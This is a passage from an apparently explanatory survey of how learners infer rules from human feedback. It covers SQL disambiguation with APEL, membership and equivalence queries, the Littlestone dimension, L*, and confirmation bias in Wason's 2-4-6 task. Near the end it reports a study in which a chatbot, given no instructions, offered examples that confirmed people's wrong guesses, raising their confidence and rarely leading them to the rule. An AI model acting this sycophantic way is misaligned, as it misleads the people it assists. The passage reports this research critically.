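1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produces up to 4,000 queries for a request. APEL merges those that give the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 most common groups. How often a group occurred serves as its starting probability.
2. APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one whose results would be most informative. It then removes records a few at a time, trying to keep the database informative until it is small enough to read.
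3. A person sees the request, the small database and up to six possible results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
4. APEL raises the probability of the queries that give the chosen result and lowers the others.

The last step uses Bayes' theorem. If s is a query, s(i) its result on database i, and r the person's answer, then

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) · p(r | s(i))

At first, APEL assumes that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Suppose the database also contains Ben, who owns both a cat and a dog. The wrong query starts with a probability of 0.6 and the right one with 0.4, and the options are "Ben", "Alice and Ben" and "none of the above". If the right query is correct, a person picks "Ben" with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. If the wrong query is correct, they pick it with probability 0.1. An answer of "Ben" therefore raises the right query's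 probability to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84

A second answer of the same kind would raise it to 0.98. APEL stops asking when one query's probability exceeds 0.9, or after three questions. A wrong answer can make the correct query less likely, but it never rules out a query completely.

In a study by Zhong and colleagues, 11 university students who had never used SQL worked on 240 requests from Spider, a collection of requests paired with queries written by database experts. The databases they saw averaged about eight records. The table gives the share of correct queries by difficulty. "Best possible" is the share of requests for which the candidates included a correct query.

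| Source of the query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most common query | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students using APEL | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Best possible with these candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students matched the experts as a group, though not individually. On average, about 2.5 students worked on each request, and Zhong and colleagues combined their answers using estimates of how reliable each student was. Accuracy was 67% with one randomly chosen student's answers and no allowance for errors.

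The comparison also depends on the answer key, which two of the researchers made by using APEL themselves. They corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries, which is why the experts scored 75%. The key may have favored the students, because they answered the same kind of question that the researchers had used to make it. But the researchers kept the original query whenever the request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

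Many of the experts' mistakes were easier to see in an example than in code. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert query returned only one name even when two people tied for youngest. When people saw a small table with such a tie, they preferred a query that returned everyone with the lowest age.

### Browsing programs or answering questions about examples

APEL had no group that read the queries. The FlashProg study by Mayer and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because it tested the program browser and the questions about passages separately. Each participant worked on three files, each with a different interface. One offered only highlighting, another added the program browser, and the third added the questions. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 places where they expected problems.

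The browser probably also reduced errors compared with the basic interface, but the evidence is weaker than for the questions (p = 0.06 against 0.01). The difference between the browser and the questions was not significant. People found the questions more useful, rating them 5.4 out of 7 against 4.2 for the browser. Fifteen people rated the questions higher, and four rated the browser higher.

Fewer than half of the participants used the browser, so reading programs may not explain why errors fell when it was available. Mayer and colleagues suggest that having the browser on screen made people look at the results for longer and catch more mistakes. The participants may also have been unusually patient, since more than 50 other people started the study but quit before the end.

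*Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger difference in a smaller study. Twelve programmers used two versions of a tool to produce regular expressions. With the first, they had to invent counterexamples themselves and mark good and bad parts of the candidate expressions, and only 4 of the 12 finished their tasks. The second generated similar strings and unusual cases, showed how the candidates treated them, and let people mark which parts of their own examples to take literally. All 12 finished with this version. Because it added several features at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the generated examples.

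### Why pairs may help

PICK shows cases in pairs because of research on how people learn to notice differences. Prasad and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson, who argued in 1955 that people learn to tell similar things apart more precisely when they see them side by side. Later work on "contrasting cases" applies this to teaching. Comparing two examples that are alike in most ways, as people do at wine tastings, draws attention to the feature that separates them, which people might miss in either one alone.

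The times 9:30 and 09:30 are a good pair in this sense. They differ only in the leading zero, so the person is likely to think about whether the zero matters. With 9:30 and 25:70, there are two separate things to notice. PICK doesn't guarantee similar pairs, because it chooses cases by which rules accept them, not by how they look. It can highlight the characters that differ, but this helps only if the strings are already similar.

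Prasad and colleagues did not compare pairs with single cases, so their experiments provide no direct evidence that pairs help. Pairs could mislead people who assume one must be right and the other wrong. In the file-path example, both strings in the first pair were acceptable.

A more basic advantage may be that people only have to recognize a right or wrong case, which is generally easier than coming up with one. PICK also keeps all past judgments on screen so people can spot one that doesn't fit the rest, though in the studies they rarely changed any.

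### When examples become hard to judge

Judging cases works best when the cases stay small even if the rules are long. An access-control policy may run to hundreds of lines, but a request is one person trying to do one thing to one resource. A complicated pattern for dates can be tested on a ten-character string. Sequences of two or three steps could distinguish the temporal-logic formulas in PICK's study.

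Database queries are harder because nobody can judge a result without looking at the data it came from. The sample databases that come with Spider had more than 33,000 records on average, far too many for a person to check. APEL's small databases mostly solved this. In a simulation with perfect answers, they also led to the right query 91% of the time, compared with 86% for the original databases. But a small table can still require a lot of work. Some students had to add 170,115 and 50,456 to pick the right total, and one question required averaging eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measured difficulty only by the number of records, so it treated such tables as simple.

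Artificial cases can also confuse people by contradicting what they know. A randomly filled table might put the United States in Asia, or give someone a birthday that doesn't match their age. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by copying values from real databases and, where possible, starting from real records. These restrictions ruled out some of the most informative databases, so the researchers relaxed them when no useful question was left.

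A request can be ambiguous even when the case is clear. One request was to count the friends of a student named Kyle, and the database contained two Kyles. Another was for "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which may or may not include a house with one room. The person who made the request could decide what it meant, but the students were interpreting someone else's words, and some spent a long time guessing. PICK has an "unsure" button for such cases, which lets people move on without voting for or against any rule.

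## Proposing one rule and asking for a counterexample

In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule and the person looks for a case where the rule is wrong. Theorists have studied these queries since the 1980s, mainly to find out how many proposals a learner needs. The number can be very small or impractically large, depending on which rules the learner may propose and which counterexamples it receives.

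### Angluin's card hands

Dana Angluin compared several kinds of question in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In one example, a learner has to work out when one poker hand beats another. Each case is a pair of hands, and the target rule accepts the pair if the first hand wins.

A membership query asks about one pair of hands, such as whether 2♠ 10♥ Q♥ 2♦ 5♣ beats J♠ 3♥ 4♥ J♥ 2♣. The answer is "no", because a pair of twos doesn't beat a pair of jacks.

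An equivalence query proposes a whole rule, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". This rule is wrong, so the person gives a counterexample. It could be the same two hands, which the rule accepts because of the twos even though the first hand loses. It could also be two hands that the rule wrongly rejects. For example, if the 2♦ becomes a 3♦ and the J♠ becomes a 7♠, neither hand has a pair, and the first wins with its queen.

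Both questions give the learner one labeled case. In a membership query, the learner picks the case, so it can only find differences it is set up to test for. In an equivalence query, the person picks a case that the proposed rule gets wrong, so a learner whose candidate rules have never included "tank" could still receive a photograph of a tank under cloud. The learner can't control which counterexample it gets, and Angluin requires a method to work with any of them.

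Angluin also defined two questions that each cover half of an equivalence query. A subset query asks whether the proposed rule accepts only the cases it should, and a superset query asks whether it accepts all the cases it should. Angluin thought such questions might sometimes be more reasonable than asking for labels. For example, it may be hard for a program that studies tumors to generate a realistic X-ray with exactly the features it needs to ask about, but it can describe those features to a doctor.

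### Halving the candidates

Suppose the learner starts with N candidate rules, one of which is the target. It proposes their majority vote, which accepts a case if more than half of the remaining candidates accept it. If the person gives a counterexample, the majority vote is wrong about that case, so at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong about it too, and the learner discards them.

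After m counterexamples, at most N/2^m candidates remain. The target rule is always among them, so N/2^m can't fall below 1, which means that

m ≤ log₂ N

With 1,024 candidates, the learner therefore needs at most 10 counterexamples. The person doesn't have to choose them well, because every counterexample removes at least half of the candidates. A membership query may remove fewer than half, because there may be no case on which the candidates split evenly.

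For example, suppose an assistant has to learn which invoices it may pay without asking. The target rule requires some combination of ten possible conditions, such as "under $500" and "from a known supplier", which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate rules. At least half of the candidate rules reject any invoice that fails even one condition, so the majority vote is "all ten conditions must hold". If the person says that the assistant should also have paid a $700 invoice, the learner drops every condition that this invoice fails. Each counterexample removes at least one condition, so there can be at most ten counterexamples. Angluin uses this method for a broader class of logical formulas.

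The person may not have to search for counterexamples. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considered a program that makes predictions while in use and receives a correction after each mistake. He showed how to turn a method that makes at most m mistakes into one that needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries, and that the reverse conversion doesn't increase the number. Someone could therefore use the assistant and correct it when it goes wrong. But nobody knows when the mistakes will come. An assistant that makes at most ten mistakes might handle routine invoices correctly for a year and then make one on the first unusual invoice.

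### When the majority vote is not a usable rule

The majority vote in the invoice example is short and easy to read. In other cases, the only way to write down the majority vote may be to list all the candidate rules and count their votes, which nobody could check by reading.

It may also fail to be the right kind of rule. Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, imagine a system that learns how someone ranks restaurants. The system proposes a full list, and the person points out two restaurants that are in the wrong order. A majority vote would put one restaurant above another whenever most of the candidate rankings do. But suppose the candidates are these three, from best to worst:

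- falafel, sushi, pizza
- sushi, pizza, falafel
- pizza, falafel, sushi

Two of the three put falafel above sushi, two put sushi above pizza, and two put pizza above falafel. The majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranked list to show the person.

Alon and colleagues avoid this problem with geometry. They give each of the n restaurants a number between 0 and 1 and rank the restaurants by those numbers. Each possible set of numbers is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and every ranking takes up the same share of the cube. A counterexample such as "falafel should be above sushi" rules out the part of the cube on one side of a flat surface. The learner finds the center of gravity of what is left and proposes the ranking at that point.

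This always gives a proper list. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut that removes the center of gravity of such a region removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%. Each counterexample therefore rules out at least 37% of the remaining rankings, compared with at least 50% if the learner could propose majority votes. Ten restaurants have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so proposing only real rankings raises the limit on counterexamples modestly, from 21 to 32.

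### When the learner may propose only candidates

The learner can need many more proposals. Suppose an alarm should respond to exactly one of 1,024 badges, and the learner may propose only rules of that form. It proposes badge 17, and the person replies that the alarm should not respond to that badge. This is a valid counterexample, but it removes only one candidate. With n badges, someone who always answers this way can force the learner to make n − 1 proposals, or 1,023 here. Angluin showed that membership queries don't help in the worst case, since asking about badge 17 also removes only one candidate.

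The problem disappears if the learner may propose that the alarm responds to no badge at all. The only possible counterexample is then the right badge. "No badge" is the majority vote of the 1,024 candidates, so this is the halving method again. Here it needs one counterexample instead of the ten that the general bound allows.

There are still good reasons to propose only candidates. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually update a model within a fixed architecture, that such models stay efficient to run, and that a combination of candidates may not mean anything to a user.

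The person in this example answers like an adversary, but an honest person could easily do the same. For example, someone who sees only the messages a filter has flagged can report false alarms but not messages the filter missed. The learner should then ask specifically for something the rule missed.

### Random counterexamples

If counterexamples come at random, the badge problem becomes easy even when the learner may propose only candidates. Suppose the learner proposes badge 17 and the right badge is 302. The two rules disagree only about these two badges, so a random counterexample is badge 302 half the time, as Braverman and colleagues explain. The learner therefore needs about two counterexamples on average, however many badges there are.

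This assumes both badges are equally likely to come up. If some come up more often than others, the learner can propose the remaining badge that comes up least often. The right badge is then at least as likely as the proposed one to be the counterexample.

A similar result holds for any finite set of N candidates. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) compares a method by Angluin and Dohrn, which needs log₂ N proposals on average, with a simpler one that needs up to 2.41 times as many. For 1,024 candidates, the first needs 10 on average and the second up to about 24. No method can do better than log₂ N − 1 on every class, so with random counterexamples, proposing only candidates takes almost no more proposals than the halving bound.

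With an infinite class, there may be no bound on the average that holds for every possible target. For example, if there are infinitely many badge numbers and high ones rarely come up, the right badge may be so rare that a random counterexample is nearly always the proposed badge. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that a bound is possible if the target rule is also random and the average is taken over both the targets and the counterexamples.

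### The Littlestone dimension

The *Littlestone dimension* is a better measure of how hard a class is to learn than the number of candidates. The alarm had 1,024 candidates, but the learner needed only one counterexample when it could propose "no badge".

Take three pictures, numbered from darkest to brightest, and four rules:

- A accepts all three pictures.
- B accepts pictures 2 and 3.
- C accepts only picture 3.
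- D accepts none.

A tree of questions can separate these rules:

```
              Accept picture 2?
              /              \
            yes               no
            /                  \
   Accept picture 1?     Accept picture 3?
      /       \             /       \
    yes        no         yes        no
     |         |           |         |
     A         B           C         D
```

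Every path through the tree matches one of the rules, so any prediction the learner makes along the way can turn out to be wrong. Someone who wants the learner to fail can force two mistakes by asking about picture 2, saying the prediction was wrong, and doing the same with the next picture.

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the greatest depth of such a tree, in which every question has two possible answers and every full path fits some rule in the class. It is 2 here. A tree of depth d needs at least 2^d rules, so the dimension of a class of N rules is at most log₂ N. A class of 1,024 brightness thresholds reaches this limit, with a dimension of 10. The dimension is only 1 for 1,024 badges, because a "yes" about any badge leaves a single rule, so a second question would have only one possible answer.

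Littlestone proved that the dimension is exactly how many mistakes the best possible method makes in the worst case. The halving method sometimes makes more, because it predicts the answer that most of the remaining rules give, while the optimal method always predicts the answer whose rules have the larger dimension. In one of his examples, five rules reject a case x and four accept it. The five that reject x each accept exactly one other case, different for each rule, so they have dimension 1. The four that accept x cover all the combinations of answers on two further cases, so they have dimension 2. The halving method goes with the five and predicts "reject". If that is wrong, it can be forced to make two more mistakes on the remaining four rules, for a total of three. Predicting "accept" is better, because after a mistake only the five rules of dimension 1 remain, and the optimal method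 makes at most one more mistake on those.

These bounds apply to equivalence queries if the learner can propose any rule. If it can propose only candidates and the counterexamples are as unhelpful as possible, the Littlestone dimension alone isn't enough to bound the number of queries, as in the badge example. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) describes this worst case using both the Littlestone dimension and the strong consistency dimension, which is roughly the number of labels needed to show that no candidate fits them all.

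### Symmetric counterexamples

Braverman and colleagues show that the Littlestone dimension is enough for a much wider range of counterexamples than random ones. They call a source of counterexamples *symmetric* if swapping the proposed rule and the target rule doesn't change which case it gives, or the probability of each case. A person who always reports the simplest mistake is symmetric if simplicity depends only on the case. So is a person who works through a fixed list of cases and reports the first mistake. A person who reports only false alarms is not symmetric, because swapping the two rules turns a false alarm into a miss.

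For a finite class of dimension d, the expected number of proposals is then proportional to d, even if the learner may propose only candidates. The main steps of the proof are:

1. Suppose the learner proposes h, the target is c, and they disagree on a case x. The remaining candidates that agree with h on x and those that agree with c on x can't both have dimension d. Otherwise, putting x above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1.
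2. Let P(h, c) be the probability that the dimension stays at d after the counterexample. Symmetry means that x has the same distribution when h and c trade places. Step 1 then gives P(h, c) + P(c, h) ≤ 1.
3. If the target came from some known distribution, the learner could draw its proposal from the same distribution. The pairs (h, c) and (c, h) would then be equally likely, so the dimension would stay at d with probability at most 1/2.
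4. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, turns this into a random way of choosing proposals that works equally well against every target.

Each counterexample therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of lowering the dimension, so the learner needs at most about 2d counterexamples on average. Braverman and colleagues also construct a symmetric source against which every learner needs a number of counterexamples proportional to d, so no method can do much better in general.

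The learner has to know how the counterexamples arise, because P(h, c) depends on it. If a real person supplied them, the learner would have to estimate this, a case Braverman and colleagues leave to future research. The proof also covers only the number of proposals, and choosing each one could take an impractical amount of computing.

### Flagging an error without correcting it

People often report that something is wrong without saying what would be right. If a program sorts email into two folders, that report is enough, because an email in the wrong folder belongs in the other one. If there are ten folders, the email could belong in any of the other nine.

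Braverman and colleagues prove that with k possible labels and symmetric counterexamples, if the person says only that a label is wrong, the expected number of proposals is at most proportional to d · k · log k, instead of d. For some classes, no method can do better. In the paper's hardest examples, learning that one of k labels is wrong removes only about 1/k of the remaining rules. Asking "which folder should it be in?" can therefore save many later questions, as long as the person knows the answer.

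### Why finite automata are hard

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Automata can describe exactly the same sets of strings as ordinary regular expressions, so they cover rules such as the patterns for times and dates in PICK's experiments.

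Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that no method can learn all finite automata from equivalence queries alone in time polynomial in the size of the target automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. The result applies when each proposal must itself be a finite automaton, and it doesn't rest on any unproven assumption.

The proof uses a family of rules that are easy to state. Each rule is about strings of 20,000 bits, divided into 100 blocks of 200. In each block, the rule requires one particular bit among the first 100 to equal the bit 100 places later. There are 100 choices of bit for each block, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ such rules. For each rule, an automaton with about 30,000 states can check whether a string satisfies it.

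If the two halves of every block in a string are identical, every rule accepts the string. If the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their bits, a rule accepts the string only if the bits it checks match in all 100 blocks. This is true of at most (3/4)¹⁰⁰ of the rules, or about one in three trillion.

Angluin showed that an automaton must misclassify a string of one of these kinds unless it is extremely large, because a smaller one can't store enough about the first half of a block to compare it properly with the second half. In this example, her argument covers any automaton with up to 400,000 states. Such an automaton either rejects a string of the first kind, which as a counterexample rules out none of the candidates, or accepts one of the second kind, which may rule out only one in three trillion. An adversary can therefore give more than a trillion true counterexamples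 and still fail to rule out over half of the candidates.

This is like the badge problem, but it has no easy solution. To propose a rule such as "the two halves of every block are identical", the learner would need an automaton with an enormous number of states.

The result depends on the counterexamples being the worst possible. With symmetric counterexamples, the learner would need at most about 1,330 of them on average, because the Littlestone dimension of this family is at most log₂ 100¹⁰⁰, or about 664. Working out what to propose might still take too long.

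### How the L\* algorithm combines two kinds of question

Membership queries alone aren't enough for automata either. An automaton may accept only one string, like a password, and the learner could ask about almost every other string before finding it. But Angluin had already shown in 1987, with an algorithm called L\*, that the two kinds of question together are enough. The learner uses membership queries to build an automaton, proposes it, and uses the counterexample to find what the automaton missed.

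L\* keeps a table of answers. Each row is for a string that the automaton might have read so far, and each column is for an ending that might follow. The entry is the person's answer about the whole string. If two beginnings get different answers with the same ending, they must lead to different states. The learner proposes an automaton once its table passes two tests:

- *Closed*: adding one symbol to a beginning never leads to a new kind of row.
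- *Consistent*: if two beginnings have the same row, they still have the same row as each other after the same symbol is added to both.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, give an example in which the target rule accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. It goes as follows:

1. The learner asks about a few short strings. It finds that the empty string is accepted, while "a" and "b" are both rejected. It treats "a" and "b" as the same state and proposes an automaton with two states.
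2. This automaton rejects "bb", which has zero a's and two b's, so "bb" is a counterexample. The learner now compares what happens when another "a" follows. The string "aa" is accepted and "ba" is not, so "a" and "b" must be different states. It proposes an automaton with three states.
3. The new automaton accepts "bab", which has only one a. The learner had been treating "b" and "ba" as the same state, but adding a "b" gives "bb", which is accepted, and "bab", which isn't. It proposes an automaton with four states, which is correct.

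The four different rows at the end are:

| Beginning | No ending | Ending "a" | Ending "b" | What the state means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | accept | reject | reject | both counts even |
| a | reject | accept | reject | odd number of a's |
| b | reject | reject | accept | odd number of b's |
| ba | reject | reject | reject | both counts odd |

Every counterexample adds at least one state, and the automaton never has more states than the smallest correct one. A target with s states therefore takes at most s − 1 counterexamples. Labeling is the larger burden, since even in this small example the full table covers 27 different strings, none longer than five letters.

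Combining the two kinds of question also helps with rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D and E)", where each letter is a property a case may have. With n properties and at most k groups joined by "or", the basic method using only equivalence queries takes time that grows as n^k. In 1992, Blum and Rudich added membership queries and reduced this to a polynomial in n and 2^k. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) made the first improvement since then in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, replacing 2^k with roughly 2^√k. But their learner proposes weighted votes over many combinations of properties, which a person could hardly check by reading.

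### Using random cases instead of the question

*Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) asks how a person or a program could judge whether a large, technical hypothesis is equivalent to the target concept. Angluin had the same worry about human experts, and suggested having the person label random cases one by one to test each proposed rule instead. If the rule gets a case wrong, that case is the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner treats this as a "yes".

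The number of cases depends on how much error is acceptable. Suppose the learner wants a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of cases, and wants to fail to get one with probability at most δ. In place of the i-th equivalence query, it needs

qᵢ = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random cases, rounded up. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 20 × (2.996 + 0.693), or 74 cases, for the first proposal and 199 for the tenth.

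The formula for qᵢ limits the chance of accepting a bad rule. A rule that is wrong on at least a share ε of cases gets q random cases all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). Substituting qᵢ for q gives δ/2^i. Each proposal is another chance to accept a bad rule, but the total δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, however many proposals the learner makes. Later proposals need more cases because the allowed chance of error halves with each proposal.

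The final rule is no longer guaranteed to be exactly right, only probably close to right on cases like those in the sample. If 1% of photographs show a tank under cloud, there is a 48% chance that 74 random photographs will include none of them. If the photographs come from the same collection as the training data, where every tank is in the sun, the rule "sunny" will pass the test no matter how many the person labels.

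A rule with a low error rate can also fail completely. Angluin shows that random cases are enough to learn a rule that accepts a single item, even when an adversary could force a huge number of equivalence queries. If the right item never comes up in a large enough sample, the learner can choose any other unseen item. Both items are rare, so the rule is almost always right, but in the badge example the alarm would respond to the wrong person.

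Mascherbauer and Aichernig's computer-checked proof shows that L\* always finishes and never returns an automaton larger than necessary, as long as every counterexample is genuine. But its answer is sure to be correct only if it never gets a "yes" to a wrong proposal. Their test program checks each proposal on 500 random strings of ten letters and on the shorter strings at the start of each. If a proposal were wrong about only one ten-letter string, this test would miss the mistake about 61% of the time.

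*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) notes that people who use L\* to study software usually approximate equivalence queries with systematic tests of the system.

### Language models that learn from counterexamples

The halving method and L\* track what each answer rules out. A language model can instead read the counterexamples and write a new rule. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested how well this works for regular expressions.

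In each round, a model received labeled strings and proposed an expression. A program compared the expression with the target and, if they differed, returned counterexamples, which were strings that only one of the two accepted. The simplest version added these strings to the prompt. A fuller version also asked the model to explain what had gone wrong and made it try again if its new expression had invalid syntax or contradicted an earlier counterexample. A control version received randomly chosen labeled strings instead of counterexamples.

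The table shows how often the model found an expression equivalent to the target. Depth is the number of "repeat any number of times" operators nested inside one another, and each figure covers 63 runs.

| Feedback | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeled strings | 50.8% | 27.0% | 3.2% |
| Counterexamples | 92.1% | 61.9% | 23.8% |
| Counterexamples, with explanation and repair | 100.0% | 77.8% | 38.1% |

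A second set contained expressions closer to those people use in practice. On the hardest of these, the full method raised the success rate from 38.9% to 74.1%, and counterexamples alone raised it to 68.5%.

GPT-5.4, a stronger model, needed less help. At its highest reasoning setting, it found 75.0% of the depth-3 expressions from random strings and 85.7% with the full method, a difference of only about two expressions because each figure comes from about 21 runs. On the depth-4 expressions, GPT-5.4 found 85.7% with the full method, compared with 38.1% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

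The repair step mattered because models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted strings already in the prompt. The halving method can't do this, since it discards every candidate that a counterexample contradicts. A program can similarly test each of a language model's proposals against all the earlier answers before showing it to a person. But this check doesn't guarantee that each counterexample will remove half of the possible rules.

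The experiment tested only whether a model can learn from good counterexamples. The program that supplied them already had the target expression and could find every difference, whereas a person usually has only an idea of what they want. Liu and colleagues point out that a program could also get counterexamples from test cases or known constraints, without the whole target. This would help someone who can state a few things that must be true of the rule but can't write the rule.

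Much of the benefit came from how the program presented the counterexamples. Instead of listing strings like S2#run and S8#run, it gave the pattern S[0-9]#run, where [0-9] stands for any digit. In a comparison using the full method, such patterns raised success at depth 2 from 47.6% to 85.7%. A person could do something similar by giving one counterexample and saying which parts of it don't matter.

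## Helping people find counterexamples

The bounds on equivalence queries assume that the person can compare a whole rule with what they want and never overlooks a difference. If the person misses one and says "yes", the learner stops with a wrong rule. If someone overlooks the error in a wrong proposal 20% of the time and the learner needs ten counterexamples, the chance that it gets all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The people who judged capture-the-flag specifications missed errors much more than 20% of the time.

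### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known evidence on how people test rules comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned whether each set fit. Wason asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

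The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects "increasing by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told both times that the numbers fit. Such tests can never reveal the mistake, because every set that increases by two is also in increasing order. To discover it, the person has to try something like 1, 7, 13, which breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one.

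Only 6 of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one announced nothing. Those who were wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8.0 for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 hadn't tried any sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down.

Hearing that a rule was wrong didn't always help. About half the time, the next set of numbers a student tried still fit the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. After hearing that "an ascending series with regular steps" was wrong, one of them proposed that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first.

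*Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 21 of the 29 students in Wason's experiment eventually found the rule. But Wason told them when they were wrong, and nobody does this for a person who wrongly answers "yes" to an equivalence query.

Wason's students were in the learner's position, since they had to discover a rule that someone else knew. A person answering an equivalence query already knows the target rule, at least roughly, and can judge any case they think of. But they still have to think of the right cases, and this is where the students went wrong.

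### When it is enough to check what the rule accepts

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students' approach is often sensible. They call it a positive test strategy: people test a rule on cases that it accepts. Whether this can expose an error depends on how the proposed rule relates to the target rule. If the target is "contains a tank", the possibilities are:

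| Proposed rule | Relation to the target | Error among the cases it accepts | Error among the cases it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine | Too narrow | None | Tank under cloud |
| Any military vehicle | Too broad | Truck | None |
| Sunny picture | Partly overlaps | Sunny field without a tank | Tank under cloud |
| Empty field | No overlap | Any empty field | Any tank |

Positive testing fails completely only when the proposed rule is too narrow, and Wason designed his task to produce this situation. Someone who checked only cases the rule rejected could never discover that it was too broad.

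When the target is rare, positive testing usually finds an error faster. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 emails are unwanted, and a filter flags 100 emails, 80 of them correctly. It then makes 20 false alarms and misses 20 unwanted emails. Someone who checks a flagged email has a 20% chance of finding an error, compared with 0.2% for an unflagged one, because the 20 misses are spread among 9,900 emails.

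More generally, if a rule accepts about the right number of cases, it makes about as many false alarms as misses. If p is the share of cases it accepts, the error rate among accepted cases is (1 − p)/p times the rate among rejected ones, or 99 times in the email example. For such a rule, positive testing is therefore more likely to find an error whenever the target covers less than half of all cases.

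Sometimes misses matter more. Klayman and Ha give the example of a serious contagious disease, where overlooking a real case is worse than treating a healthy person. The efficient way to find misses is to check whether the rule accepts cases known to belong to the target. In the email example, the filter misses 20 of the 100 unwanted emails, so checking a random unwanted email also has a 20% chance of finding an error.

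Unlike Wason's students, a person answering an equivalence query knows the target rule, so they can do this. A learner should therefore ask them to look through some cases that the proposed rule accepts, and to think of cases they would want it to accept and check whether it does. This won't catch every error. For example, the tanks they think of may all be in sunshine, so they wouldn't notice if the rule rejected tanks in other light.

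How a learner describes the two groups may also matter. Klayman and Ha discuss a version of the 2-4-6 task by Tweney and colleagues (1980), in which the experimenter called each set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People were much more successful, even though they did less negative testing than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried examples of each. A learner could similarly describe what it rejects as a category of its own, such as "pictures I would file under *no tank*".

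People may search better for counterexamples when the rule isn't their own. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but not when they also had to come up with them. In an equivalence query, the learner comes up with the rule and the person only has to assess it.

### Cases suggested by an AI assistant

A person who can't think of a counterexample could ask a language model for cases to consider, but this may backfire if the model chooses cases that fit the rule. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, giving 557 people a modified 2-4-6 task whose rule was "three even numbers". Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another set that fit the rule, instead of letting them make up their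 own. There were three rounds. The table shows four of the five groups.

| How the chatbot chose sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident and almost never found the rule.

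Batista and Griffiths show that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who believed the examples were random. Suppose that one in 50 sets of even numbers increases by two. A random draw is then 50 times as likely to produce 8, 10, 12 under the rule "even numbers increasing by two" as under the rule "any even numbers", so the set looks like strong evidence for the narrower rule. But if the chatbot chose the set because the person had guessed the narrower rule, it would have shown the same set whichever rule was true, so the set is not evidence for either.

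Random sets worked better than deliberate contradictions, probably in part because the contradictions were too close to the person's rule. If a person guessed "increasing by two", the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which still increases in equal steps, so the person could move to another rule that is also too narrow. A random set such as 40, 6, 18 rules out much more at once.

Language models seem to share the habit that misled Wason's students. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models played 1,200 rule-discovery games, and those that relied more on positive tests were less likely to find the rule. Having a program choose the cases, for instance at random or from those on which the candidate rules disagree, is probably safer than asking a chatbot for "some examples to check".

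### Paying people to beat a classifier

Because people can't check a trained classifier by reading it, researchers have also asked them to look for its errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One classifier flagged hate speech and another flagged adult content, so that companies could keep their advertisements off such pages.

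Random checks are a slow way to find the worst errors. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

It took several attempts to make the task work:

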